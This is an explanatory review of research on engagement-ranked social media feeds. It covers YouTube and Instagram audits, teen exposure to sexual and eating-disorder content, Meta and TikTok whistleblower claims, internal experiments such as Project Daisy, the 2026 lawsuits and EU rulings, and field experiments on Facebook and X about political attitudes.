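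Neither method directly shows whether the recommendations were worse than what the viewer would otherwise have watched. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 125 real people's viewing histories, many of them deliberately drawn from heavy viewers of far-right channels. Four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had chosen, while the others followed suggestions from the homepage or from the list beside each video.

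On average, the bots that followed suggestions watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second test, bots switched from far-right to moderate videos. After about 30 moderate videos, far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from beside the videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

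These results are compatible with those of Haroon and colleagues. An account that has watched only far-right videos can get far-right suggestions that are milder than the videos a real person with that history would have picked. However, the experiment used histories from late 2021 and 2022, so it counts any earlier influence of recommendations as the person's own choice. Comparisons with a newest-first feed have the same limitation.

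The review article *Systematic review* found that six of seven studies implicated YouTube's recommendations in paths to extremist videos. In one, viewers could get from an anti-extremist video to an extremist one in two clicks. Such a study can show that a path exists, but measuring how many people take it requires data on real viewers. Based on the studies that have such data, YouTube probably hasn't drawn large numbers of ordinary Americans into political extremism since 2019. Those studies provide little evidence about other countries or about short videos, which have since become a large part of the site.

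### Sexual videos on Instagram Reels

Viewers of ordinary YouTube videos usually choose from several titles, but on Instagram Reels, TikTok and YouTube Shorts, the software chooses the next video and viewers decide only how long to watch it. Subscriptions and outside links, which led to much of the viewing in the YouTube studies, are less important in these feeds.

In November 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported on test accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child and teenage influencers on Instagram. Its reporters had noticed that many of these children's followers were adult men, some of whom had also shown an interest in sexual material. Instagram's Reels feed showed the test accounts suggestive footage of children and overtly sexual videos of adults, with advertisements for well-known brands in between. When the accounts also followed some of the adult followers,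 the recommendations became more disturbing. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results.

Meta said that the tests had manufactured an experience unlike what billions of people see. That is probably true, since most people don't follow only child gymnasts. But the Journal was imitating a small group that includes people who may be a danger to children, so a comparison with the average user doesn't address its concern. The result is also consistent with Ding's description of TikTok's software. If many people who watch child gymnasts also watch sexual videos, a system that learns from viewing patterns can link the two kinds of video without identifying what either shows. Only Meta could check whether this caused the result.

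In June 2024 the Journal reported a second set of tests, which used accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The Journal and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had run the tests separately over seven months. The accounts followed nobody, and the testers watched mildly sexual videos, such as women dancing seductively, to the end and skipped the rest. Videos from adult sex-content creators appeared in as little as three minutes, and within 20 minutes promotions from such creators dominated the feeds.

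Meta called the experiment artificial and said it had recently reduced the amount of sensitive material teenagers might see. The accounts did behave more consistently than a real teenager would, but a 13-year-old who is curious about sex might well linger on such videos. Similar tests on TikTok and Snapchat did not fill the accounts' feeds in the same way. Watch time is important on those apps too, so the comparison suggests that Meta could have given teenagers' accounts a safer feed while still using watch time as a signal.

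*AutoLike* describes a study of YouTube in Ethiopia by Nigatu and a co-author, who used interviews and test accounts. They found that YouTube could recommend sexual videos even to people who had shown no interest in them and had searched for something as innocent as a television show.

### Self-harm and eating disorders

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested TikTok in 2022 with eight accounts registered to 13-year-olds, two each in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Researchers paused on and liked videos about body image and mental health, and recorded the first half hour. One account received a video about suicide within 2.6 minutes, and one received eating-disorder material within eight minutes. One account in each country had a username that mentioned losing weight, and these four accounts received about twelve times as many videos about self-harm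 and suicide as the other four.

TikTok objected that the accounts didn't behave like real people, and that the group had counted helpful videos, such as stories of recovery, along with harmful ones. The second objection is more serious, because a video about recovering from anorexia may help one viewer and upset another, but it differs from one that gives advice on starving. With only eight accounts, the comparison between usernames is also unreliable. The accounts liked videos as well as pausing on them, so the test can't show the effect of viewing time alone.

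In 2024 the same group tested YouTube by simulating a 13-year-old American girl who had just watched her first video about eating disorders. The group ran the simulation 100 times and collected 1,000 recommendations. It judged about a third to be harmful eating-disorder videos, and nearly two thirds concerned eating disorders or weight loss. YouTube said it worked with mental-health experts to improve what it recommended to teenagers.

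A site that recommends similar videos will inevitably make some related suggestions. But the group considered a third of them harmful, which is worrying because YouTube had said that it limited such recommendations for teenagers. The test measured suggestions after a single relevant video, so it doesn't show how often girls come across a first one.

*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher and Miralles-Pechuán, 2025) examined 3,000 videos that TikTok, YouTube and Instagram showed to accounts with a registered age of 13 or 18. When the accounts only scrolled on YouTube, the researchers judged 15% of the videos shown to the 13-year-old accounts to be harmful, compared with 8.17% for the 18-year-old accounts. The younger accounts reached their first harmful video after about three minutes on average.

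If age protections had been working well, the younger accounts would have seen fewer harmful videos. The result doesn't prove that YouTube recommended worse videos because an account belonged to a child, since chance differences early in a session can lead to different recommendations for two accounts. The 15% also covers many kinds of harm, so it isn't the share of videos that were sexual or about self-harm.

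### What former staff told the BBC

Tests by outsiders can show what a platform recommends, but not what its managers knew or decided. In March 2026 the BBC published accounts from more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, mostly about how Meta and TikTok had competed for viewers of short videos.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, was on a team that had worked to reduce "borderline" content, which is harmful but legal and includes misogyny and conspiracy theories. He alleged that a senior vice president then decided to stop limiting such posts when users were engaging with them, because the company was losing to TikTok. He said, "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down."

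Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, said the company launched Reels in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. Safety staff needed the Reels teams' agreement to introduce protections, and he said those teams had an incentive to refuse because toxic material got more engagement. Meta assigned 700 staff to expand Reels, according to another former senior employee. Meanwhile, safety teams could not get two child protection specialists or ten more people to work on elections.

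Motyl gave the BBC an internal comparison of comments on Reels with comments on Instagram's main feed:

| Kind of comment | Prevalence on Reels compared with the main feed |
|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 75% higher |
| Hate speech | 19% higher |
| Violence and incitement | 7% higher |

These figures describe comments on the videos, so they don't show that Reels recommended more harmful videos. They also don't include the rates on the main feed. If 4 in 10,000 comments there were bullying, a rate 75% higher on Reels would be 7 in 10,000. Part of the difference may arise because Reels shows people's videos to many strangers, who may be ruder than friends in any kind of feed.

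Another internal document that Motyl supplied attributed the spread of outrage to algorithms that treat attention as approval. Sensitive posts attract "disproportionate engagement", it said, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it". But some of the BBC's material predates the competition with TikTok. The passage comparing Facebook's feed to fast food closely matches the November 2018 memo on outrage and clicks, which a researcher wrote before Reels existed.

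Ding said that TikTok's engineers changed the algorithm almost weekly to gain market share, and that he began to see more borderline videos after users had been browsing for a while. A member of the company's safety staff, whom the BBC called Nick, showed reporters its internal list of complaints. A case about a politician who had been compared to a chicken ranked above a report from a 16-year-old in Iraq about sexualized images that purported to show her. Nick said TikTok wanted good relations with governments. His evidence is about how quickly staff dealt with complaints. That speed affects how long a harmful video can be recommended, but it doesn't show how the algorithm ranks the video.

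Both companies rejected the allegations. Meta denied deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain and pointed to its protections for teenagers' accounts. TikTok called the claims fabricated and said that separate teams handled child-safety cases.

The published evidence that Meta and TikTok deliberately weakened their moderation is not conclusive, although an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Whistleblowers Expose Meta and TikTok's AI Algorithms Amplifying Harmful Content* (2026) states it as fact. Tim's account of the decision at Meta is specific and plausible, and it fits what Motyl said about the pressure to expand Reels. But Tim is anonymous, and MyJoyOnline's version of the report includes no document recording the decision and no measurement of how much more borderline content users then saw.

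### From test accounts to ordinary users

Test-account results can also go out of date quickly. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier audits of TikTok and found that many results held only for a short time. Giving the bots slightly different interests or measuring personalization another way could lead to completely different findings. So a test from 2022 or 2024 is weak evidence about what the same app recommends in late 2026.

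Scripted accounts also send a clearer signal than most real users, who watch videos on other subjects too, such as football and cookery. Mosnar and colleagues cite research in which people escaped a narrow feed by deliberately switching to other subjects. But people who are depressed or have an eating disorder may behave more like scripted accounts than the average user does, and may be less able to switch, so an average over all users can hide what happens to them.

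In October 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta study of 1,149 teenagers on Instagram during the 2023–24 school year. Researchers surveyed the teenagers and examined a sample of the posts each had seen over three months. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the sampled posts were what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% among the others. These included posts that prominently displayed certain body parts or judged body types.

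These teenagers were using their own accounts as they normally would, so Meta couldn't dismiss the result as artificial. But the posts in this category were much milder than the worst videos in the outside tests, and the study covered all posts, not just those Instagram recommended. Meta's researchers also couldn't tell whether the posts made the teenagers feel worse or whether teenagers who already felt bad had sought them out. A ranking system that responds to viewing time could produce the same difference either way, because it would show more of these posts to anyone who kept looking at them.

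## Likes, compulsive use and the evidence on young users

Meta's study of teenagers and body image couldn't show whether the posts made anyone feel worse. Research on social media and mental health usually has the further problem that it can't isolate the effect of one feature, because it compares heavy users with light ones, or people who quit an app with people who keep it. Using an app combines exposure to a ranked feed with like counts, notifications, messages from friends, bullying and lost sleep. Testing one feature requires changing it and leaving the rest alone. Companies can do this easily, and the documents Haugen leaked describe a good example.

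### Hiding like counts on Instagram

Instagram's experiment, which staff called Project Daisy, hid like counts on other people's posts but let users see the counts on their own. The company hoped that teenagers would worry less about likes and compare themselves less with others. It also wanted to signal that it "cares about wellbeing", according to internal documents quoted in *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a working paper from the Harvard Kennedy School.

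The paper reproduces the results of surveys that compared users who had hidden counts with a control group. After seven weeks, about 5,500 younger users gave these average answers, where a higher score means "more" or "better":

| Survey question | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| How meaningful was the time you spent on Instagram? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
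| How free did you feel to express yourself? | 3.43 | 3.39 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you received? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding other people's counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |

Young people compared likes slightly less often, by about 0.14 SD. They approved of the change but felt no better when they looked at their feeds. According to the paper's summary, Daisy had positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but that describes their opinion of the change better than their reported feelings. One participant liked that after an unpopular post, "I'll be the only one that will notice if it flopped". Another used the counts to decide which memes were worth reading.

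Hiding the counts also slightly reduced engagement. Teenagers gave 1.0% fewer likes and 2.7% fewer comments, but the time they spent on the app didn't measurably change. Among all users, time spent fell by about 0.3%. Instagram's revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points.

Facebook tested the same change in Australia, with less encouraging results. Younger users worried less about being judged. But those who had tried hidden counts gave them a lower score for making Facebook better (2.94 out of 5) than those who hadn't (3.20). The researchers recommended dropping the project on Facebook, where teenagers made up only about 5% of users.

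For Instagram, they tentatively recommended a launch in March 2020, but called it "a judgment call" because the findings didn't strongly support it. Their main argument in favour was that policymakers, journalists and academics were enthusiastic. Another internal document discussed blocking the launch because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue. Instagram released the feature in May 2021 as a setting that users had to switch on. It explained that hiding the counts had helped some people and annoyed others.

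The surveys support that explanation, since people did find it harder to see what was popular. The revenue figures support another, that the company wanted to protect its revenue, and the documents don't show which mattered more. The choice of default probably determined how many teenagers the feature reached. If Stray's estimate that only 1 or 2% of people use such settings holds here, an optional Daisy would have changed little for most teenagers.

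Teenagers in Daisy could still see their own disappointing totals, so it tested only part of what likes do. In 2020, the psychologist Hae Yeon Lee and colleagues tested the effect of those totals by randomly giving some adolescents fewer likes than their supposed peers. Those who got fewer felt more rejected and had more negative thoughts about themselves, and adolescents who had been bullied by other children were the most vulnerable. The experiment shows that getting fewer likes can hurt, but a short task can't show whether the feeling lasts or adds up over the years.

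### A week without Facebook

In 2020, Meta ran its best-known internal experiment on mental health, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. Some people stopped using Facebook entirely for a week. According to documents quoted in a court filing, which Reuters reported on in November 2025, they reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and Meta then called off further work. The filing came from lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta, so it presents the documents from the plaintiffs' point of view.

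Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. It argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it and would answer accordingly. The filing quotes a Meta researcher who wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

The objection is reasonable, and it applies to every study of this kind, because nobody can quit Facebook without noticing. But it is a weaker reason to stop the research, because Meta could have changed the ranking for some users without telling them and then asked everyone the same questions about mood. Users who didn't know their feed had changed would have had little reason to expect to feel better. Such a test would also have isolated the effect of the ranking, which Mercury could not do.

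Independent economists have run larger studies in which people gave up an app for longer. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections and found that their well-being improved by 0.09 SD. Before the 2020 election, a team that again included Allcott worked with Meta to study about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users, comparing people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. Leaving for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 SD on Facebook and 0.04 SD on Instagram.

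These results point in the same direction as Mercury's, so Mercury is harder to dismiss as a fluke. But the average benefit is small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional well-being. The participants were adults, and an election may be an unusually good time to avoid Facebook, so the effect on a 14-year-old in an ordinary month could be quite different.

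Some of the harm may not depend on engagement-based ranking. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which happened at different times from 2004 onwards. They found that students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook reached their college, and they thought unfavourable comparisons with other students were the most likely reason. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006 and no like button until 2009, so looking through classmates' profiles may have been enough to cause this harm.

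### Habits and time limits

Feeds that maximise viewing time could also harm people by keeping them on an app when they want to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness" in their model. The companies' own research is more specific on this point.

In October 2024 NPR and Kentucky Public Radio read passages that Kentucky's attorney general had failed to black out properly in a lawsuit against TikTok. According to the complaint, TikTok had calculated that a user forms a habit after watching 260 videos. The state's lawyers added that videos can be as short as eight seconds, so an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. This greatly overstates the finding because it assumes every video lasts eight seconds and treats a habit as an addiction. A user watching the median of 90 videos a day would take about three days to reach 260.

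The complaint also cites TikTok's research linking compulsive use with anxiety and with loss of memory, empathy and analytical skills. The link is a correlation. Anxious people may scroll more to distract themselves, and scrolling may also make them more anxious. TikTok said the complaint had picked out misleading quotations and used old documents out of context.

TikTok tested a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after 60 minutes, though they can dismiss the prompt in a second. It had little effect, reducing their average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, a fall of 1.4%. The documents also show that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage.

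Stronger tools can have larger effects. In a 2022 study, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let American adults set daily limits on their use of apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The limits were optional, but they cut use of those apps by about 16% over 12 weeks. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. But the tool worked on the whole phone, so the study can't show how much of the problem comes from ranking and how much from autoplay, notifications or boredom.

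Estimates of how many people have a serious problem vary with the definition. A 2019 study by Facebook researchers put the share of American users with "problematic use" at no more than 3.1%, which would still be millions of people. They counted people who reported both that they lacked control over their use and that it harmed their sleep, work or relationships. The Wall Street Journal later reported an internal Facebook estimate that 12.5% of users had compulsive use that affected such parts of their lives.

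### How a small average can hide harm

Psychologists who doubt the alarm about teenagers and screens usually point to how small the correlations are. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in the United States and Britain and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This figure covers televisions and computers as well as social media, and because it is a correlation, it could overstate or understate the true effect. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens make most teenagers miserable.

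A small average effect is much easier to reconcile with harm to a minority. Suppose a feature lowers the well-being of one teenager in ten by 0.5 SD, which would be a serious effect, and does nothing to the other nine. The average falls by only 0.05 SD, close to what the 2020 deactivation study found. If the same feature also raises the well-being of another one in ten by 0.5 SD, the average doesn't change.

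There is some evidence that people differ in this way. Ine Beyens and colleagues asked 63 Dutch adolescents about their mood several times a day for a week. They reported in 2020 that 46% felt better after passively using social media, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. The exact shares are unreliable because there were so few participants. An exploratory analysis in the 2020 deactivation study suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the Instagram effect and people over 35 for most of the Facebook effect.

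Meta's own surveys show the same pattern, which can easily mislead in both directions. According to an internal slide from 2019, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The 32% figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, as Meta pointed out after the slide leaked in 2021. Most of these girls said Instagram made no difference or made them feel better. Meta was right to correct the slide, but a third of a vulnerable group is still a large number of girls, and their answers would barely affect an average across all teenagers. The surveys also relied on girls to judge what caused their feelings, which is difficult for anyone.

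This doesn't mean that every feature with no average effect is harming someone. A researcher who divides a sample into enough groups will find one that seems to be harmed, so researchers need to choose the groups before analysing the data. Daisy's survey could have included separate results for teenagers who were already anxious about likes, but the published tables divide users only by age.

Averages across all users are especially poor at detecting the effects of ranking. In the company experiments of 2020, a newest-first feed cut time on Instagram by 10%. If the benefit of leaving Instagram grew in proportion to the time saved, a 10% cut would improve well-being by about 0.004 SD, which would take about two million participants to detect reliably. Ranking can also affect people through what it shows them, such as a run of videos about dieting. Even if that effect were large for the few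 users who get such a feed, a study that averaged across all users would miss it.

*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, the review of Haugen's documents, counts 19 internal studies in which Meta's researchers made 70 recommendations for helping those users. Daisy was one of the milder ideas. Several recommendations concern ranking directly, such as steering people towards other subjects after they have sought out a lot of fashion and beauty posts, or promoting posts from close friends. Others would add natural stopping points to endless scrolling.

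### What the American cases decided

American courts have had to decide cases without waiting for better experiments. The Los Angeles jury that heard Goodrow's testimony found on 25 March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, Common Dreams reported in *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The plaintiff, now a young woman, says she became addicted to their platforms. The judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube did the same within days.

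The jury found that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict concerned the design as a whole and its effect on one person, so it can't establish how much ranking, autoplay, endless scrolling and likes each contributed, or how common such harm is.

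A New Mexico jury had reached a verdict against Meta a day earlier. The state had sued mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram and over what Meta told the public about safety, so the case is less relevant to whether feeds cause compulsive use.

The largest case ended without a ruling on any feature. In August, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland before a jury with only an advisory role (Bansal, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, 2026). Less than ten days later, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. It admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The judge approved the deal after a hearing (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

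The settlement requires Meta to change several features for teenagers:

- Instagram and Facebook must hide like and reaction counts by default.
- Teenagers must have the option of a chronological feed that isn't personalised.
- Meta must limit daily use and night-time access, and interrupt long sessions with prompts to pause.

The first item reverses Instagram's 2021 decision about Daisy. If Meta hides only what Daisy hid, Meta's own results suggest that teenagers will compare likes slightly less often and otherwise feel much the same. The time limits could have a bigger effect than TikTok's prompt if teenagers can't dismiss them. Ranking by engagement remains the default, and the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix.

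About $5 billion of the money depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta must also extend the night-time block and tighten the daily limit. The condition reflects the fact that teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram can open TikTok instead. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data, but Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute expects the audit reports to stay confidential. The public may therefore never learn whether hidden counts or time limits helped.

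The settlement covers only the attorneys general, so school districts and individuals can continue their cases. These cases can make evidence public as well as win money. The public learned about Mercury from the school districts' filing.

### The European Commission and the feed itself

The European Union has come closer to judging individual features. Isola explained in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026) that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them (Article 35). The European Commission, which enforces the law, can therefore act against a platform for neglecting a risk without proving that the design made a particular person ill.

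In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok in breach over infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", Stokel-Walker reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). It also judged TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA*. TikTok's test of the 60-minute prompt supports that judgment. The company called the Commission's findings "categorically false".

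The Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Facebook and Instagram in July, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026). A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can still answer, though Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, described this one as an order to disable autoplay and infinite scroll.

On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to deal with the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed, which recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before.

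Investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Because their concern was repetition, they chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. They concluded that TikTok's methods of varying the feed didn't work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The investigation goes beyond the earlier tests with scripted accounts, but outsiders can't check it yet because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

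TikTok may already hold better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026, the company kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. His case alone can't show whether the changes would have helped him, but comparing the control group with other users could show how far the changes reduced exposure, and perhaps whether vulnerable users fared better.

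The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. None of its findings against TikTok or Meta was final in early November. A confirmed breach could cost a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue. In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would bar platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement. The word "solely" could weaken the rule considerably, because large platforms already combine engagement with other signals. A company might comply by pointing to the quality predictions and surveys it uses now.

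## Whether ranked feeds change political attitudes

Ranking by engagement tends to put more political anger into people's feeds, but people can read angry posts for years without changing their minds. The largest field experiments on whether ranking changes political attitudes, run on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, detected no change. Two smaller experiments on X, in 2023 and 2024, detected changes, but the changes differed between the two experiments.

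According to a common theory, people engage more with posts that suit their politics, so the ranking shows them more of these, and they grow more partisan. Data on 208 million American Facebook users fit the first part of this theory. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Prithvi Iyer, 2023) reports that liberals and conservatives had less political news in common among the stories they saw than among those they could have seen, and even less among those they clicked on or reacted to. Both the ranking and sharing between users contributed to this. The data don't show whether anyone's views changed as a result.

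### Three changes to Facebook's feed in 2020

Meta ran its election studies with outside academics, who had the final say over the analysis and took no payment from the company. Meta could not block any results. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that made the academics less independent.

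Three of the experiments changed people's feeds for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a newest-first feed. A second experiment, with about 23,000 Facebook users, removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds. The third, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers ranked all posts from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning lower, including posts unrelated to politics.

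The table shows what share of the content people saw on Facebook came from sources on their own political side and what share came from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources with no clear leaning.

| Facebook feed | From the user's own side | From the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Newest first | 48.1% | 18.7% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% |
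| Own side's sources lowered | 36.2% | 27.9% |

The newest-first feed showed people less content from both political sides. It also showed them over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources and cut uncivil posts by almost half. People who had this feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube.

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. With a newest-first feed, people knew about as much about the election as before and were no more or less likely to vote. Those who saw no reshared posts may have known slightly less about the news. Andrew Guess, who led the first two experiments, said in an announcement from Princeton SPIA (2023) that there was "limited evidence" of any effect on political attitudes, although ranking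 and reshares strongly affected what people saw.

These experiments were large enough to detect quite small effects. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight kinds of attitude, including affective polarization, extreme views and belief in false claims. They could confidently rule out a change of 0.12 standard deviations or more in any of them, and seven of the eight estimates were no larger than 0.03. They also ran 272 tests on subgroups, such as strong partisans and people who used to see a lot of politics, and found no significant effects.

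One likely reason is that Facebook users saw little politics. For the median user, 6.9% of posts were political, and 55% of those came from like-minded sources. A typical participant with an ordinary feed saw 267 posts a day, so roughly 18 would be political, 10 of them from like-minded sources. Cutting posts from those sources by a third would then remove only three or four political posts a day. People also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

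Seeing more content from the other political side may not reduce polarization much either. Two earlier field experiments tested this, and polarization fell in one and rose in the other.

### Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's ranking was unusual during these experiments because, around the election of 3 November 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the ranked feed halfway through the study. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation, when some of that protection came from the emergency changes.

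Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Meta's data to count views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower than at other times. Guess and colleagues had found that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy material than the newest-first one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the lower share of views could explain a considerable part of that difference.

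The emergency changes probably can't explain the whole gap in untrustworthy posts between the two feeds. For every 100 such posts in the newest-first feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's total by 24% for the whole experiment and hadn't affected the newest-first feed, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without them, still 22% fewer than the newest-first feed. The changes covered only about half of the experiment, so the true correction is smaller. But this is only a rough check, because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledge that a surge of election falsehoods could have affected their estimate.

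Guess and colleagues wrote in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a partial defence, but readers could not learn from it that the system had changed during the study.

It is less clear what the criticism means for political attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues, for example, surveyed attitudes only after the election, when the emergency changes were probably in force. If those changes made the ranked feed calmer than usual, all three experiments compared a milder version of ranking with the alternatives and could have missed an effect of the normal one. But Bagchi and colleagues measured how trustworthy the news was, not how hostile, so they had no direct evidence that the results on polarization would have changed.

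Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that Haugen made two similar objections. She said Meta had already introduced some of its most aggressive election protections in the months before the vote. She also said that by the autumn of 2020, thousands of users had joined very large groups that would have flooded even a newest-first feed with problematic posts. If she is right about the groups, turning off the ranking came too late to undo part of its effect. An experiment on X later tested a version of this idea.

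### Switching X's ranking on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a ranked "For you" feed, which was the default, and a newest-first "Following" feed. This allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help. Through the polling firm YouGov, they paid American users to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the newest-first feed before and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning ranking on as well as turning it off, whereas the Facebook study had tested only turning it off.

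| Feed before and during the experiment | Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Followed a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest first throughout | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Newest first, then ranked | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Ranked throughout | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Ranked, then newest first | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed became more critical of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and of the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Gauthier and colleagues found a conservative shift of 0.12 SD across all the questions on policy and current news combined. That would move someone in the middle of the political range to about the 55th percentile. The true effect could be between 0.04 and 0.21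 SD. Engagement with X rose by 0.14 SD.

Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The group that started with the ranked feed was three times as large as the other, so the result isn't due to a lack of participants.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization). The estimates were almost exactly zero, which agrees with the Facebook results. The ranked feed did make people's opinions on the news of 2023 somewhat more conservative.

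Republicans and independents accounted for most of the average shift, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

### Why switching it off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from accounts they don't yet follow. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Users who later return to the newest-first feed still follow those accounts and keep seeing their posts.

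To check this, the researchers looked at the newest-first feeds that people would have seen at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. The two groups did not differ in this way at the start. This is direct evidence that earlier ranking can still affect what people see in a newest-first feed.

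The experiment is weaker evidence that followed accounts keep opinions from changing back. The most direct test would be to turn the ranked feed on for people, turn it off again and survey them some months later, but the experiment included only one switch. The change in following also reached few people. The share who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4. Much of the shift in opinion therefore probably came directly from what the ranked feed showed people. Opinions can also last without reinforcement, so someone persuaded by a post that the Trump investigations are unfair can go on believing it without seeing more such posts.

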